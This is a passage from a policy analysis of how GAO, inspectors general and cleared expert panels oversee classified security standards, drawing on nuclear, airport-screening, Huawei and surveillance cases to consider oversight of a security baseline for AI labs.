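GAO could say less about whether the standard was adequate, but it could compare it with the Energy Department's own DBT for sites where terrorists might try to release radioactive material. It reported that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous and, without naming any weapons, that the department's list included some that the NRC's did not.

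A comparison of this kind shows which standard is tougher, but both might be too weak, or the tougher one might be excessive. GAO never declared the NRC's standard inadequate. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told its auditors that they had nothing to contradict the NRC's view of the number of attackers, but stressed that the size of an attack was uncertain and that there was little intelligence on threats to nuclear plants.

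### The 2007 comparison and its public version

Shays also asked GAO to compare how the government protects weapons-grade nuclear material at two kinds of site. The Energy Department is responsible for government-owned sites, while the NRC regulates companies that store and process similar material, mostly under contract to the department. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) is the public summary of the findings.

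Both agencies had raised their standards after 2001, but the new standards differed. The Energy Department relied heavily on the *Postulated Threat*, a government assessment of likely threats to nuclear weapons facilities. The NRC had helped write it but did not think it applied to commercial sites. The NRC had also limited its own DBT to what it thought a private guard force could handle. GAO argued that the same material deserves the same protection wherever it is, and recommended a common DBT. Both the NRC and the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons programme refused.

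A careful reader of the public summary can infer which standard was tougher from the limit for private guards and from the fact that company guards lacked the legal authority to acquire fully automatic weapons, but the summary doesn't state it outright. In 2006, GAO had openly called the NRC's standard for power plants less rigorous than the Energy Department's.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the advocacy group whose director testified to Shays's subcommittee, was more specific. Its *GAO Report* named the two commercial sites, in Tennessee and Virginia, and said they were protecting against about half as many attackers as the government's weapons sites, and against less lethal weapons. Neither the names nor the numbers can be confirmed from GAO's summary, which omits them. POGO also suggested that GAO had found industry influence on the standard for these two sites. GAO had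 made that criticism of the DBT for power plants, although it noted that the NRC used a similar process for both standards.

POGO also complained about delay. It reported that GAO issued a 40-page classified report in February 2007, and that the NRC and the Energy Department then took six months to agree on a four-page public version. GAO's dates partly support this. The classified report is dated 16 February and the public one 11 September, nearly seven months later.

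However, Shays asked for a public summary only after he had received the classified report, and GAO dates its work on the summary from May to September. GAO therefore had about four months to write the summary and get it cleared. It mentions no dispute over the wording. It lists the public document as seven pages, including footnotes and standard text about GAO itself, and does not give the length of the classified report. POGO may still be right about the negotiations, but nothing GAO published shows that the two agencies held up the summary for six months.

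Without Shays's request, there might have been no public version. POGO had already reported in 2005 that the two commercial sites had lower standards, but citizens would have had no confirmation from GAO that the two agencies' standards differed.

The public version did allow open argument. Three weeks later, the NRC (2007) replied in a letter to Shays that the two kinds of site held different forms and quantities of material, some of it less attractive to terrorists. It also objected that the *Postulated Threat* was a Defense Department document that did not represent the intelligence agencies as a whole. GAO had described it as the work of the intelligence community, led by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The NRC quoted GAO's 2006 praise for its logical process but left out the criticism of that process. Readers could check the quotation against the public report, but they could not check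 who was right about the *Postulated Threat* because that document was secret.

### What happens to the recommendations

GAO cannot order an agency to act, but it lists all three of its 2006 recommendations to the NRC as "Closed - Implemented". The NRC did roughly what GAO had asked in the first. Its threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before taking on any responsibility for collecting outside comments, and another branch is the first to evaluate those comments.

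The label "implemented" is less accurate for the second recommendation, where it overstates what the NRC did. GAO had asked for explicit criteria, including how the commissioners would weigh each factor. It closed the recommendation after the NRC published its 2007 regulation, which clarified that an "enemy of the state" typically means a foreign military. That met only part of the request. GAO's explanation does not indicate that the NRC ever set out how to weigh the cost of a defence against the likelihood of an attack, which the commissioners had disagreed about in the case of the two weapons.

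When an agency disagrees with GAO, GAO can do little except repeat its recommendation. In 2008 it published a summary of a classified report on research reactors and recommended that the NRC reassess the consequences of an attack, using assumptions that reflected a fuller range of expert opinion. The NRC disputed several parts of the report, and GAO restated its recommendation. Congress could have forced the NRC to reassess, so GAO's influence depends on members of Congress who are willing to act on its findings.

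GAO's findings also tend to come late. The NRC approved its revised DBT in April 2003 and plants had to meet it by October 2004, but GAO's criticism did not become public until April 2006. A three-year delay matters less for a reactor, which stays in the same place for decades, than it would for an AI lab, which may have replaced its models and much of its computing equipment in that time.

### GAO's leadership and funding in late 2026

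Sceptics can check the evidence behind GAO's audits of public programmes but not evidence from classified files, so GAO's reputation for neutrality, which is now in dispute, matters more when it relies on those files.

Orice Williams Brown has been GAO's acting head since Dodaro retired in December 2025. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland for the 15-year post. Ueland is a senior official in the White House budget office, which has fought with GAO over whether the administration illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, reported that the budget director, Russ Vought, had called GAO "hyper partisan", and that the administration argued GAO had no authority over the executive branch. If agencies took the same view of requests for records, auditors might have to go to court to see a secret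 standard.

By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates for GAO leader to the president. The last search took more than a year, but this time members had 24 hours to suggest names, according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate committee handling the nomination complained that the commission never met to discuss candidates. The Senate committee approved Ueland 8–7 along party lines on 1 December.

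Bracken (2026), in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, reported that Ueland had promised not to be "a stooge" or "a lackey". The article also quoted a letter in which 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regarded GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". The full Senate had not yet voted. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reported that Thom Tillis, a Republican, had blocked his party from including Ueland in a single vote on a group of nominees.

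GAO's budget is also uncertain. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a 25 per cent cut in May and that Senate Republicans proposed an increase of nearly 6 per cent, to $860 million, in November. Congress had until 11 December to settle the budget or pass another temporary measure. A large cut would probably hurt classified reviews badly, because they need specialists with security clearances and can take more than a year.

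### Could GAO examine an AI lab?

No GAO review of security at private AI labs is publicly known, and GAO has no general right to inspect private companies. It has a right to federal agencies' records, and many government contracts extend that right to the contractor's records about the contract. An AI lab that sells a model to the military might therefore have to show auditors some of its files, but it could still refuse to show them how it protects an unreleased model that it has not sold to the government.

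The nuclear reviews show that GAO can establish more when a regulator exists. For its 2006 review, auditors and security specialists visited four privately run plants, read their security plans and interviewed guards without managers present. They also read 27 NRC inspection reports. The plants were used to federal inspectors, and the NRC already held much of the evidence. No federal agency is known to inspect AI labs against a binding security standard, so GAO could not obtain similar reports about them.

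A committee could still ask GAO to examine the security guidance that section 6601 requires from the NSA. Auditors could compare drafts with the AI companies' comments, as they did with the nuclear standard, and report publicly whether officials had weakened the guidance after companies objected. This would work only if the NSA kept its drafts and took the companies' comments in writing, rather than mainly by telephone or in unrecorded meetings.

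The NSA is also an intelligence agency, so Directive 114 would apply. GAO could argue that security advice for companies is not core intelligence work, and might get to see the guidance and the companies' comments on that basis. The NSA would have a much better case for withholding its assessments of foreign hackers, which auditors would need to judge whether the guidance matched the threat. If the Commerce Department wrote the standard instead, GAO would have its ordinary right to the department's files, though probably not to the intelligence behind them. Congress could avoid the problem by writing into the law that created a baseline an explicit right for GAO to see both the threat assessments and the labs' inspection results.

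## What can inspectors general find, and what protects them?

Inspectors general work inside an agency, so they can test how a secret standard operates from day to day without waiting for a request, whereas GAO reads the agency's files from outside and usually does so only when a committee asks. Inspectors general are also easier to obstruct, because the officials they criticise control the databases they need and can often decide who may read their findings.

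### An auditor inside the agency

An inspector general leads an office of auditors and investigators attached to a federal agency. Congress created 12 of these posts in a 1978 law, and 70 now exist, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress.

Inspectors general can read the agency's records directly, subpoena documents, question people under oath and hire their own staff. They report on their work twice a year, including recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The agency head can add comments but must send the report to Congress unaltered within 30 days. Inspectors general can also report a particularly serious or flagrant problem in a "seven-day letter" to the agency head, who has seven days to pass it to Congress unaltered.

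Like GAO, inspectors general can only recommend changes. Under the U.S. Code, an agency has 12 months to finish acting on a recommendation. If it misses that deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report until the agency acts.

Agency heads normally may not block an inspector general's inquiry, but Congress made exceptions for some departments that handle secrets. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security can stop an audit that needs sensitive information about intelligence or counterterrorism if the secretary decides this is necessary to preserve national security. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to send them to Congress with a response. The Code gives the defence secretary a similar power over the NSA's inspector general, and requires the secretary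 to explain any use of it to the armed services and intelligence committees within seven days.

A secretary who used this power would therefore alert Congress to the inquiry, which may explain why officials seem to avoid using it. NBC News' *DHS warned its independent watchdog that Noem can kill its investigations* (2026) quoted Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, as saying that in his experience no agency had invoked it.

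### Testing airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), screens airline passengers using secret procedures. The DHS inspector general tests these procedures by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. When screeners miss an item, the auditors try to find out whether the equipment, the procedure or the screener failed.

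In June 2015 ABC News reported leaked results from one round of tests, in which the undercover staff got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96 per cent. But the public did not learn how hard the tests were. Missing a device that experts had designed to exploit the scanners' weaknesses would be less alarming than missing an ordinary handgun in a bag.

The inspector general, John Roth, completed the full report that September. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) testified to Congress that the results were classified Secret, but Roth could still describe the kinds of failure. At a U.S. House hearing, a member quoted his account of failures in the technology, in TSA's procedures and by its staff, with "layers of security simply missing".

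Failures in procedures matter most for judging the standard. If a screener follows the rules and still misses a bomb, the rules are inadequate, and better enforcement would not help. Covert tests can therefore reveal more than a mock attack that stays within a design basis threat (DBT), if the testers can try things the rules did not anticipate.

The inspector general published later results only as short summaries. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment, but gave no failure rate. That November, a source familiar with the classified report told ABC News that the rate was "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent. The chairman of a House committee called the classified briefing on those tests "disturbing" and reminded members that its contents had to stay secret, International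 Airport Review reported. After separate tests of checked baggage, the office made three recommendations but did not disclose them, according to HSToday.

A passenger can learn from these summaries that someone independent tests the checkpoints and keeps finding weaknesses, but not whether screening got better or worse after 2015. The two leaked failure rates suggest some improvement, though the second is approximate and the public does not know whether the two rounds of tests were equally hard.

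TSA also has a say in what the auditors may publish about it. In a dispute over a report on airport computer systems, the inspector general objected that TSA wanted to black out details it had previously left public. HSToday cited the number of serious weaknesses on servers at San Francisco's airport, which had appeared in a May 2015 report.

### A finding that TSA's leaders could not read

In 2025 DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general's testers then questioned whether the scanners could reliably detect threats hidden in shoes. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, a key finding was classified Top Secret, and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, allowed only 13 people to see it. They included three members of Congress and two of the inspector general's staff, but nobody from TSA's leadership, which would have had to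 fix the problem.

The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, repeatedly asked the department to lift the restriction. He issued the final report on 1 November 2025. The department should have said within 90 days whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. Noem told Congress under oath that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but on 4 March 2026 Cuffari wrote to TSA that he had received no evidence of this, "written or oral". TSA may have made changes without telling him, but if so, no independent auditor had checked them.

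The dispute was still publicly unresolved that November. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the policy had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). The congressman could not explain what worried him, so the public had to decide whether to believe him or Mullin, who was defending his own department's policy.

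In a letter released by Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, Cuffari listed 11 cases in which the department had denied his office access to information. TSA, for example, would not let auditors directly search the database it uses to check passengers. It instead gave them extracts that they could not verify. In two other cases, intelligence agencies outside the department had approved access to tightly restricted programmes, but DHS's intelligence office refused to carry out the final administrative step.

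Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever formally used the power to halt one of his inquiries. The department had withheld the information without invoking that power, so it did not have to give Congress the written reasons a formal halt would require. An official can therefore delay an audit for months by refusing access, and Congress may hear about it only if the inspector general complains.

DHS disagreed. Its general counsel wanted the auditors to justify their requests in more detail. The Hill reported that he had also asked for a list of all their investigations so that Noem could consider whether she might ever need to stop one, but that he told a senator neither of them had tried to. The department gave Cuffari no good reason for keeping the shoe finding from TSA's own leaders for so long, though there can be good reasons to limit who sees a weakness that terrorists could exploit.

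### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the uranium storage building before any guard saw them in person.

The Energy Department's inspector general began an inquiry within days of the break-in. His staff interviewed guards, alarm operators and managers, and examined records from that night. A month after the break-in, he published the findings in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

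The alarms had worked, but the guards responded badly. One officer's camera showed the activists cutting the fence, but he did not notice. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the building assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists did not notice them until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender, and he then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks.

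A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders broke into Y-12 had been out of order for about six months. Managers at Y-12 had given cameras a lower repair priority than a similar weapons plant in Texas did. They received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody had worked out how the faults together affected the site's security.

Until then, Y-12 had excellent ratings. Quarterly reports had described its equipment and guards as performing well, and senior officials considered it one of the best sites in the nuclear weapons complex. But those reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, based its high ratings on the reports. The layers of oversight agreed largely because they were repeating the same claims.

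Federal officials at the site also told investigators that they could not make the contractor repair equipment if the contractor had reported the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. A separate federal review in May 2012 had correctly found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it had tested only the alarms, not how the guards would respond to them.

None of this depended on how demanding the site's DBT was. GAO had found that the Energy Department's standards were generally tougher than the NRC's, yet three lightly equipped protesters reached the outer wall of the building. The inspector general could explain why in detail without publishing the number of attackers in the DBT, because almost all the failures were in enforcement. Openness was also easier because the public already knew about the break-in and the site had begun fixing the faults.

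The inquiry has a weakness as evidence that inspectors general can find security failures, because it came after the break-in. The office had previously warned that the department managed and trained its guards inconsistently across its sites, but it had not publicly identified the failures at Y-12. The break-in was also visible, whereas model weights could be stolen without anyone noticing, so an inspector general who waited for a visible theft might never investigate.

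The office kept returning to the site. On 29 August 2012 a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle. Investigators found that many guards and supervisors had received the questions and answers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that the investigators found no proof that anyone intended to cheat, but doubted the contractors' explanations. Three years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) examined the site's security upgrades. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quoted the report's finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on its security system without meeting a requirement to plan how the parts would work together.

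### Who may report a classified problem

Guards at Y-12 knew equipment was broken long before the inspector general's staff asked them about it. When a problem is classified, insiders like them need a lawful way to report it.

The main route to Congress under the U.S. Code is to report an "urgent concern", which broadly means a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. Employees of the intelligence agencies and their contractors can use this route. Someone at the NSA, for example, can write to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the NSA's own.

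The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency head must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days of receiving it. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to protect the secrets. The employee cannot challenge these decisions in court.

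In 2019 the executive branch showed that it could block this route. An intelligence employee had complained about President Trump's phone call with a foreign leader. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity, so the director of national intelligence did not have to send the complaint to Congress. Congress later gave the inspector general who receives a complaint sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern.

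Employees of a private AI lab do not qualify just by reading a classified baseline. They might if their company is a contractor to an intelligence agency, but the problem they report would still have to concern an intelligence activity. An engineer could perhaps argue that the NSA's work on the baseline was one. A lab's poor security for its own commercial model would be much harder to describe that way.

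Another, broader part of the same law allows any "individual" who follows the security rules to disclose classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general, even if they lack clearance for that information. A lab employee could probably use it to tell the NSA's inspector general that a classified standard was too weak. But it does not require anyone to pass the complaint to Congress, and its protection against penalties for disclosing secrets would not stop a private employer from firing someone.

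Evidence of a lab's own failures would mostly be trade secrets. A 2016 law protects people who give trade secrets to a federal official in confidence, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. While the baseline remains advice, a lab that ignores it has not necessarily broken any law, so an employee who reports this would have a weaker claim to protection than if the baseline were binding.

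### The removals of January 2025

The president can remove most presidentially appointed inspectors general for any reason, but a 2008 law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In 2022 Congress began requiring a more substantive explanation. In January 2025 President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without the required notice, including the Defense Department's, who receives urgent concerns from NSA staff. He told reporters that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs.

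Several of the inspectors general Trump had removed sued. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the removals had broken the law but did not order their reinstatement, because Trump could give the required notice and remove them again. The notice rule can therefore force a president to give reasons for a removal, but it cannot prevent the removal. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that a recent Supreme Court decision on the president's removal powers, *Trump v. Slaughter*, has left it unclear how far Congress could strengthen the protection.

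The same review found that many posts were still vacant and that some offices had political appointees in management, a marked break with past practice. It cited an early analysis that found a sharp fall in the number of reports from some offices. In autumn 2025, the White House budget office withheld money for more than a month from the council that coordinates inspectors general. The council's shared website of reports went offline, along with some of the forms people use to report wrongdoing.

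Defenders of the system can reply that the office remains after an inspector general is removed, as do its career auditors and their legal duties and powers. A deputy normally takes over, and the president can choose someone else only from people who have recently worked in an inspector general's office. In a GAO survey, some inspectors general and their staff argued that temporary leaders were no less independent than permanent ones, because they had the same powers and were usually career employees.

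A recent DHS audit gives this reply some support. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the audit, published that November, which found that TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers had kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them. However, Cuffari had kept his job in the 2025 removals, so the audit is better evidence that an office can keep working under political pressure than that it can recover from losing its leader.

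The reply is also less convincing for highly classified work. An ordinary audit involves a team, and others can check much of its evidence. In the shoe case, only two people in the inspector general's office could read the key finding. If one of them had been a temporary leader hoping for the permanent job, that person would have had a reason not to press the secretary, and few others would have known enough to object.

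### Which inspector general could examine an AI baseline?

Inspectors general usually oversee one agency, though their authority can extend to its contractors and grant recipients. If the NSA wrote a classified security baseline for AI labs and the Commerce Department inspected the labs, no single inspector general's office could examine both the intelligence behind the baseline and the security measures at the labs.

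| Inspector general for | Could examine | Could not fully reach | Who can halt the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | How the agency wrote the baseline, including its drafts and intelligence on attackers | Commerce's inspection files, or lab records unrelated to the NSA's work | The defence secretary |
| Commerce Department | Whether its inspectors tested the labs and made them correct failures | The NSA's drafts and intelligence | Nobody under the 1978 law |
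| Intelligence community | Work under the director of national intelligence, such as a shared threat assessment | Commerce's inspections and the labs themselves | The director of national intelligence |

The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency had based its standard on what it knew about foreign hackers, because the directive that lets intelligence agencies withhold core intelligence from GAO does not limit their own inspectors general. The public would still depend on the inspector general's unclassified reports to learn the answer.

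Inspectors general would find it harder to investigate the labs, because they can subpoena documents from private companies only as part of their own duties. In a 2001 case about trucking firms, a federal appeals court held that the Transportation Department's inspector general could not take over the department's job of checking whether companies obeyed safety rules. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore probably audit the department's inspections of AI labs, but could not run an inspection programme if the department had none.

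Congress has created special inspectors general before when responsibility was split among agencies. The one for Afghanistan's reconstruction could examine every federal agency's spending on it, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only that department's share. No special inspector general now exists, but Congress could create one for AI security with access to the NSA's intelligence, the Commerce Department's inspections and the labs' records.

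## What do cleared panels of outside experts add?

Auditors and inspectors general mostly compare what officials did with what they were supposed to do. GAO could show that the NRC had dropped weapons from its nuclear standard after companies complained about the cost, but it never said that the final standard was too weak. To say that, its auditors would have needed their own estimate of what attackers could do to a reactor. A panel of outside experts with security clearances can make such an estimate without assuming that the official description of the attacker is correct. For example, a structural engineer can calculate whether a wall would survive a particular bomb, and a former government hacker can study a lab's network and work out how to get in.

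A panel can therefore say more than an auditor about whether a standard is adequate, but its conclusion is still a judgement. People who cannot see the evidence have to trust the experts, and whether that trust is justified depends on who chose the experts, what they could read and who edited their report.

### Choices in setting up a panel

An agency that picks the panel reviewing its own standard can pick people who already agree with it. Congress can instead give the choice to the National Academies, a private body it chartered to advise the government on science, or have the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them. Whoever chooses will struggle to avoid conflicts of interest. Most people who know how to defend an AI lab have worked for one, and many own shares in one, while people without such ties may know too little to spot a weak standard.

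Executive agencies grant the clearances, even for panels that Congress creates, and can be slow to process applications. The need-to-know test still applies to each file, so a fully cleared expert may never see a crucial document.

The wording of the panel's task can also decide the answer. Suppose officials asked a panel whether AI labs were meeting a baseline set at Security Level 2. The panel could truthfully answer yes without mentioning that this level does not cover bribed employees. A panel that picks its own questions can raise that problem, but it may spend months on one that nobody with the power to act cares about.

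The agency reviews a panel's draft for secrets before publication, as it does with GAO's reports. A panel is in a stronger position if the agency agrees beforehand to remove only protected details and leave the conclusions unchanged, and if the panel may tell readers when a cut has weakened its evidence.

### Closed meetings under American law

Most outside panels that advise federal agencies come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act normally requires agencies to choose members with a fair balance of views, announce meetings and let the public attend. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting by explaining in writing why it would involve a subject covered by a legal exception. There are exceptions for classified information and for confidential business information, and a panel on AI lab security would need both. A committee that meets in private must still publish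 a summary of its activities at least once a year.

The act has separate rules for the National Academies. The Academies must name a committee's proposed members and let the public comment on them, and the agency that asked for the advice may not control the committee's work. If the final report contains secrets, the Academies must publish a shorter version without them, so the agency cannot keep the whole study secret.

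### The fire risk in nuclear fuel pools

The Academies applied this model to nuclear security after the attacks of September 2001. Used fuel is still hot and highly radioactive when it leaves a reactor, so operators keep it in a deep pool of water. Some analysts had argued that plants packed these pools too densely. They said that if an attack drained a pool, the metal cladding around the fuel could overheat and catch fire, spreading radioactive material over a large area. The nuclear industry and the NRC thought these claims exaggerated the danger.

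The National Research Council, the part of the Academies that carries out such studies, explained in *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) that these conflicting public claims led Congress to ask for a study. Congress set four questions: the risks of pool storage, the advantages of dry casks over pools, the merits of different casks, and the danger that terrorists would attack the fuel or use it in a "dirty bomb". It asked for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public.

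The NRC paid for the study through a grant to the National Academy of Sciences, but the Academies chose the panel's 15 members, who included structural engineers, specialists in heat transfer and experts on explosives. The panel delivered its classified report in July 2004.

The panel disagreed with the NRC on several points. The NRC had treated a successful attack on a pool as very unlikely. The panel concluded that nobody could put a meaningful probability on such an attack, that the NRC could not dismiss the pools as targets, and that terrorists might even prefer them. In passages that the Nuclear Security Coalition compiled in *Safety & Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2005), the panel pointed out that the pools had weaker structural protection than reactor cores and typically held several times as much long-lived radioactive material.

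The panel also found that draining a pool could, under some conditions, start a fire that spread through the fuel and released large amounts of radioactivity. It accepted that the NRC had made progress in analysing the problem, but said more work was urgently needed, including analysis of individual plants, because differences between their pools affect what an attack would do to them. In the meantime, it recommended two fairly cheap precautions: surrounding the hottest fuel with older, cooler fuel, and installing water sprays that would still work if the building were damaged.

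The industry's critics did not get everything they wanted either. The panel thought plants would always need pools for recently removed fuel, and it left the NRC to decide whether operators should move older fuel into casks sooner. According to the press release reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Spent nuclear fuel storage poses terrorist threat*, the panel also judged that terrorists were unlikely to steal enough fuel for a dirty bomb. It still wanted the NRC to review its protection of loose fuel rods against theft by insiders.

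Auditors could hardly have reached these conclusions, because nothing in the NRC's files would have shown that the probability estimates were unsound or that rearranging the fuel would help. But the panel said it left some issues unexamined because it ran out of time or could not get the information it needed from the NRC. It did not assess whether the plants' guards and surveillance were good enough, and recommended that someone independent do so.

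### The dispute over the public version

The Academies wrote to the NRC on 12 November 2004 asking it to review the draft public report, and the NRC listed its reply in *NAS Document* (2004) a month later. The public report appeared on 6 April 2005, about nine months after the classified version.

About three weeks before the public could read the Academies' report, the NRC released comments criticising it, according to NEI Magazine. The agency's chairman had told Congress that some of the panel's recommendations lacked a sound technical basis. The director of the Academies' study called the NRC's account "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings.

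The NRC was entitled to disagree, and it needed some time to check that the draft contained nothing useful to terrorists. But the NRC, whose own analysis was under review, also influenced when its critics could publish, and for three weeks only it could describe the findings. The two sides could have prevented this one-sided account by agreeing not to comment before publication.

The panel's chairman, Louis Lanzerotti, said that the public version contained every finding and recommendation in the classified one, with only the protected details removed. GAO's public reports on nuclear security were similar in this respect, but the Academies also had a legal duty to publish.

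The panel found that secrecy was making the fuel less safe. The NRC restricted its analyses so tightly that plant operators and cask makers could not easily use them to fix weaknesses. Members of the public also complained to the panel after NRC staff told them they had no "need to know". The National Research Council fully agreed that the NRC should not release information that would help terrorists, but recommended that the agency share more with operators and cask makers. A classified baseline for AI labs could cause the same problem if the engineers who had to meet it could not read the analysis behind it.

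Plants later adopted versions of both precautions, and in 2009 the NRC issued a rule requiring them to prepare to keep fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. The panel was probably only one of several reasons for these changes, because the NRC had begun working on such measures before the study.

Congress asked the Academies to study spent fuel again after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Burnell (2016), writing for the NRC in *Taking a Look at an Independent Review of Spent Fuel Pool Safety*, said the new study would also follow up on the earlier recommendations. In the meantime, the NRC had decided not to require plants to move fuel into casks sooner. The new panel criticised the analysis behind that decision for leaving out sabotage, which had prompted the first study. A panel that disbands after reporting cannot stop an agency from returning to its old assumptions, and here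 more than a decade passed before another panel pointed out that the NRC had done so.

### Britain's yearly grade for Huawei

Britain tried a standing board that assessed the same company every year. British telephone networks used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and officials worried that China's government could exploit weaknesses in the equipment. Since 2010, staff with high-level security clearances had examined Huawei's source code and hardware at a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. In what Commsrisk called an unusual arrangement, Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre answered to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

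In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was the deputy, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei and British telecoms companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre every year to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre's work. The auditors examined matters such as whether Huawei could influence the centre's findings through its budget or hiring, but did not judge the source code.

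The HCSEC Oversight Board published an overall verdict each year. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". It reached the same conclusion in 2017.

In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board changed its verdict. It wrote in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covered the year to March 2018, that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. The board attributed the problem to Huawei's engineering, not to the centre, which had done the technical work that the NCSC required. The centre could not reliably confirm that the source code it had examined was the code that ran on British networks, and Huawei was using an old third-party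 software component that would soon stop receiving security updates.

In 2020 the board still offered only limited assurance about the long-term risks, although the centre's technical abilities had improved and Ernst & Young had found no major concern about its independence, Digital Watch reported in *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

Because the board had used almost the same wording for years, readers could compare its reports and notice the drop in 2018. They could also tell that the board had reached an unfavourable verdict even though Huawei executives sat on it. The members conveyed this without publishing source code or explaining how to break into a network.

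The earlier favourable grades are harder to interpret. Huawei's bad engineering practices predated 2017, so the board may have been too generous in 2016, when the centre had seen less of the evidence. A grade reflects what the experts have found so far, and a good one can mean they have not looked hard enough. It would help if a panel on AI labs published what it examined each year alongside its verdict.

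Britain also had strong leverage over Huawei because it could keep the company's equipment out of its networks. In July 2020 it ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made the company's chip supply less reliable. An American panel on lab security would have no comparable leverage unless some agency could penalise a lab that scored badly.

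### The privacy board's verdict on phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a standing US body that can read classified files and publish its conclusions. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007 to check that counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board picks its own subjects and can request records from any executive agency, including the NSA. It must by law make its reports public as far as the protection of classified information allows.

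Its best-known report, from January 2014, examined the phone records programme that Wyden and Udall had been unable to name. The members reviewed classified material about the terrorism cases that officials had presented as successes, and could not identify one involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali terrorist group, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

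The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters thought that the government's legal interpretation was reasonable and that the NSA could continue the programme with stronger safeguards. One of them, Rachel Brand, rejected the majority's way of measuring the programme's value, arguing that a programme's failure to stop an attack so far did not prove that it never would.

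A panel judging whether a security baseline was adequate could disagree in the same way about what an absence of known thefts proved. Publishing the opposing views would at least show citizens what the experts disagreed about, which a unanimous summary might hide.

The report is strong evidence that cleared outsiders can test officials' claims about a classified programme and publish a blunt answer, but much weaker evidence that they would expose a problem unknown to the public. The board was free to discuss the programme because Snowden had revealed it seven months earlier and the government had since confirmed its existence. If a standard were still secret, the members would have to persuade the agencies to release enough facts for their verdict to make sense. They had some success with this in their next report, in July 2014, when officials declassified further details of another surveillance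 programme at the board's request.

### How easily a panel can disappear

In January 2025 the White House told the privacy board's three Democratic members to resign, and President Trump removed them when they refused. One Republican member remained. The board needs a quorum of three members to open new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

Two of the former members sued. A district judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but in December a federal appeals court held that the president could remove them at will. The board then had one member. It still exists in law with all its powers, so the president and the Senate could revive it by filling the seats. However, a president who dislikes its reports has little reason to nominate anyone.

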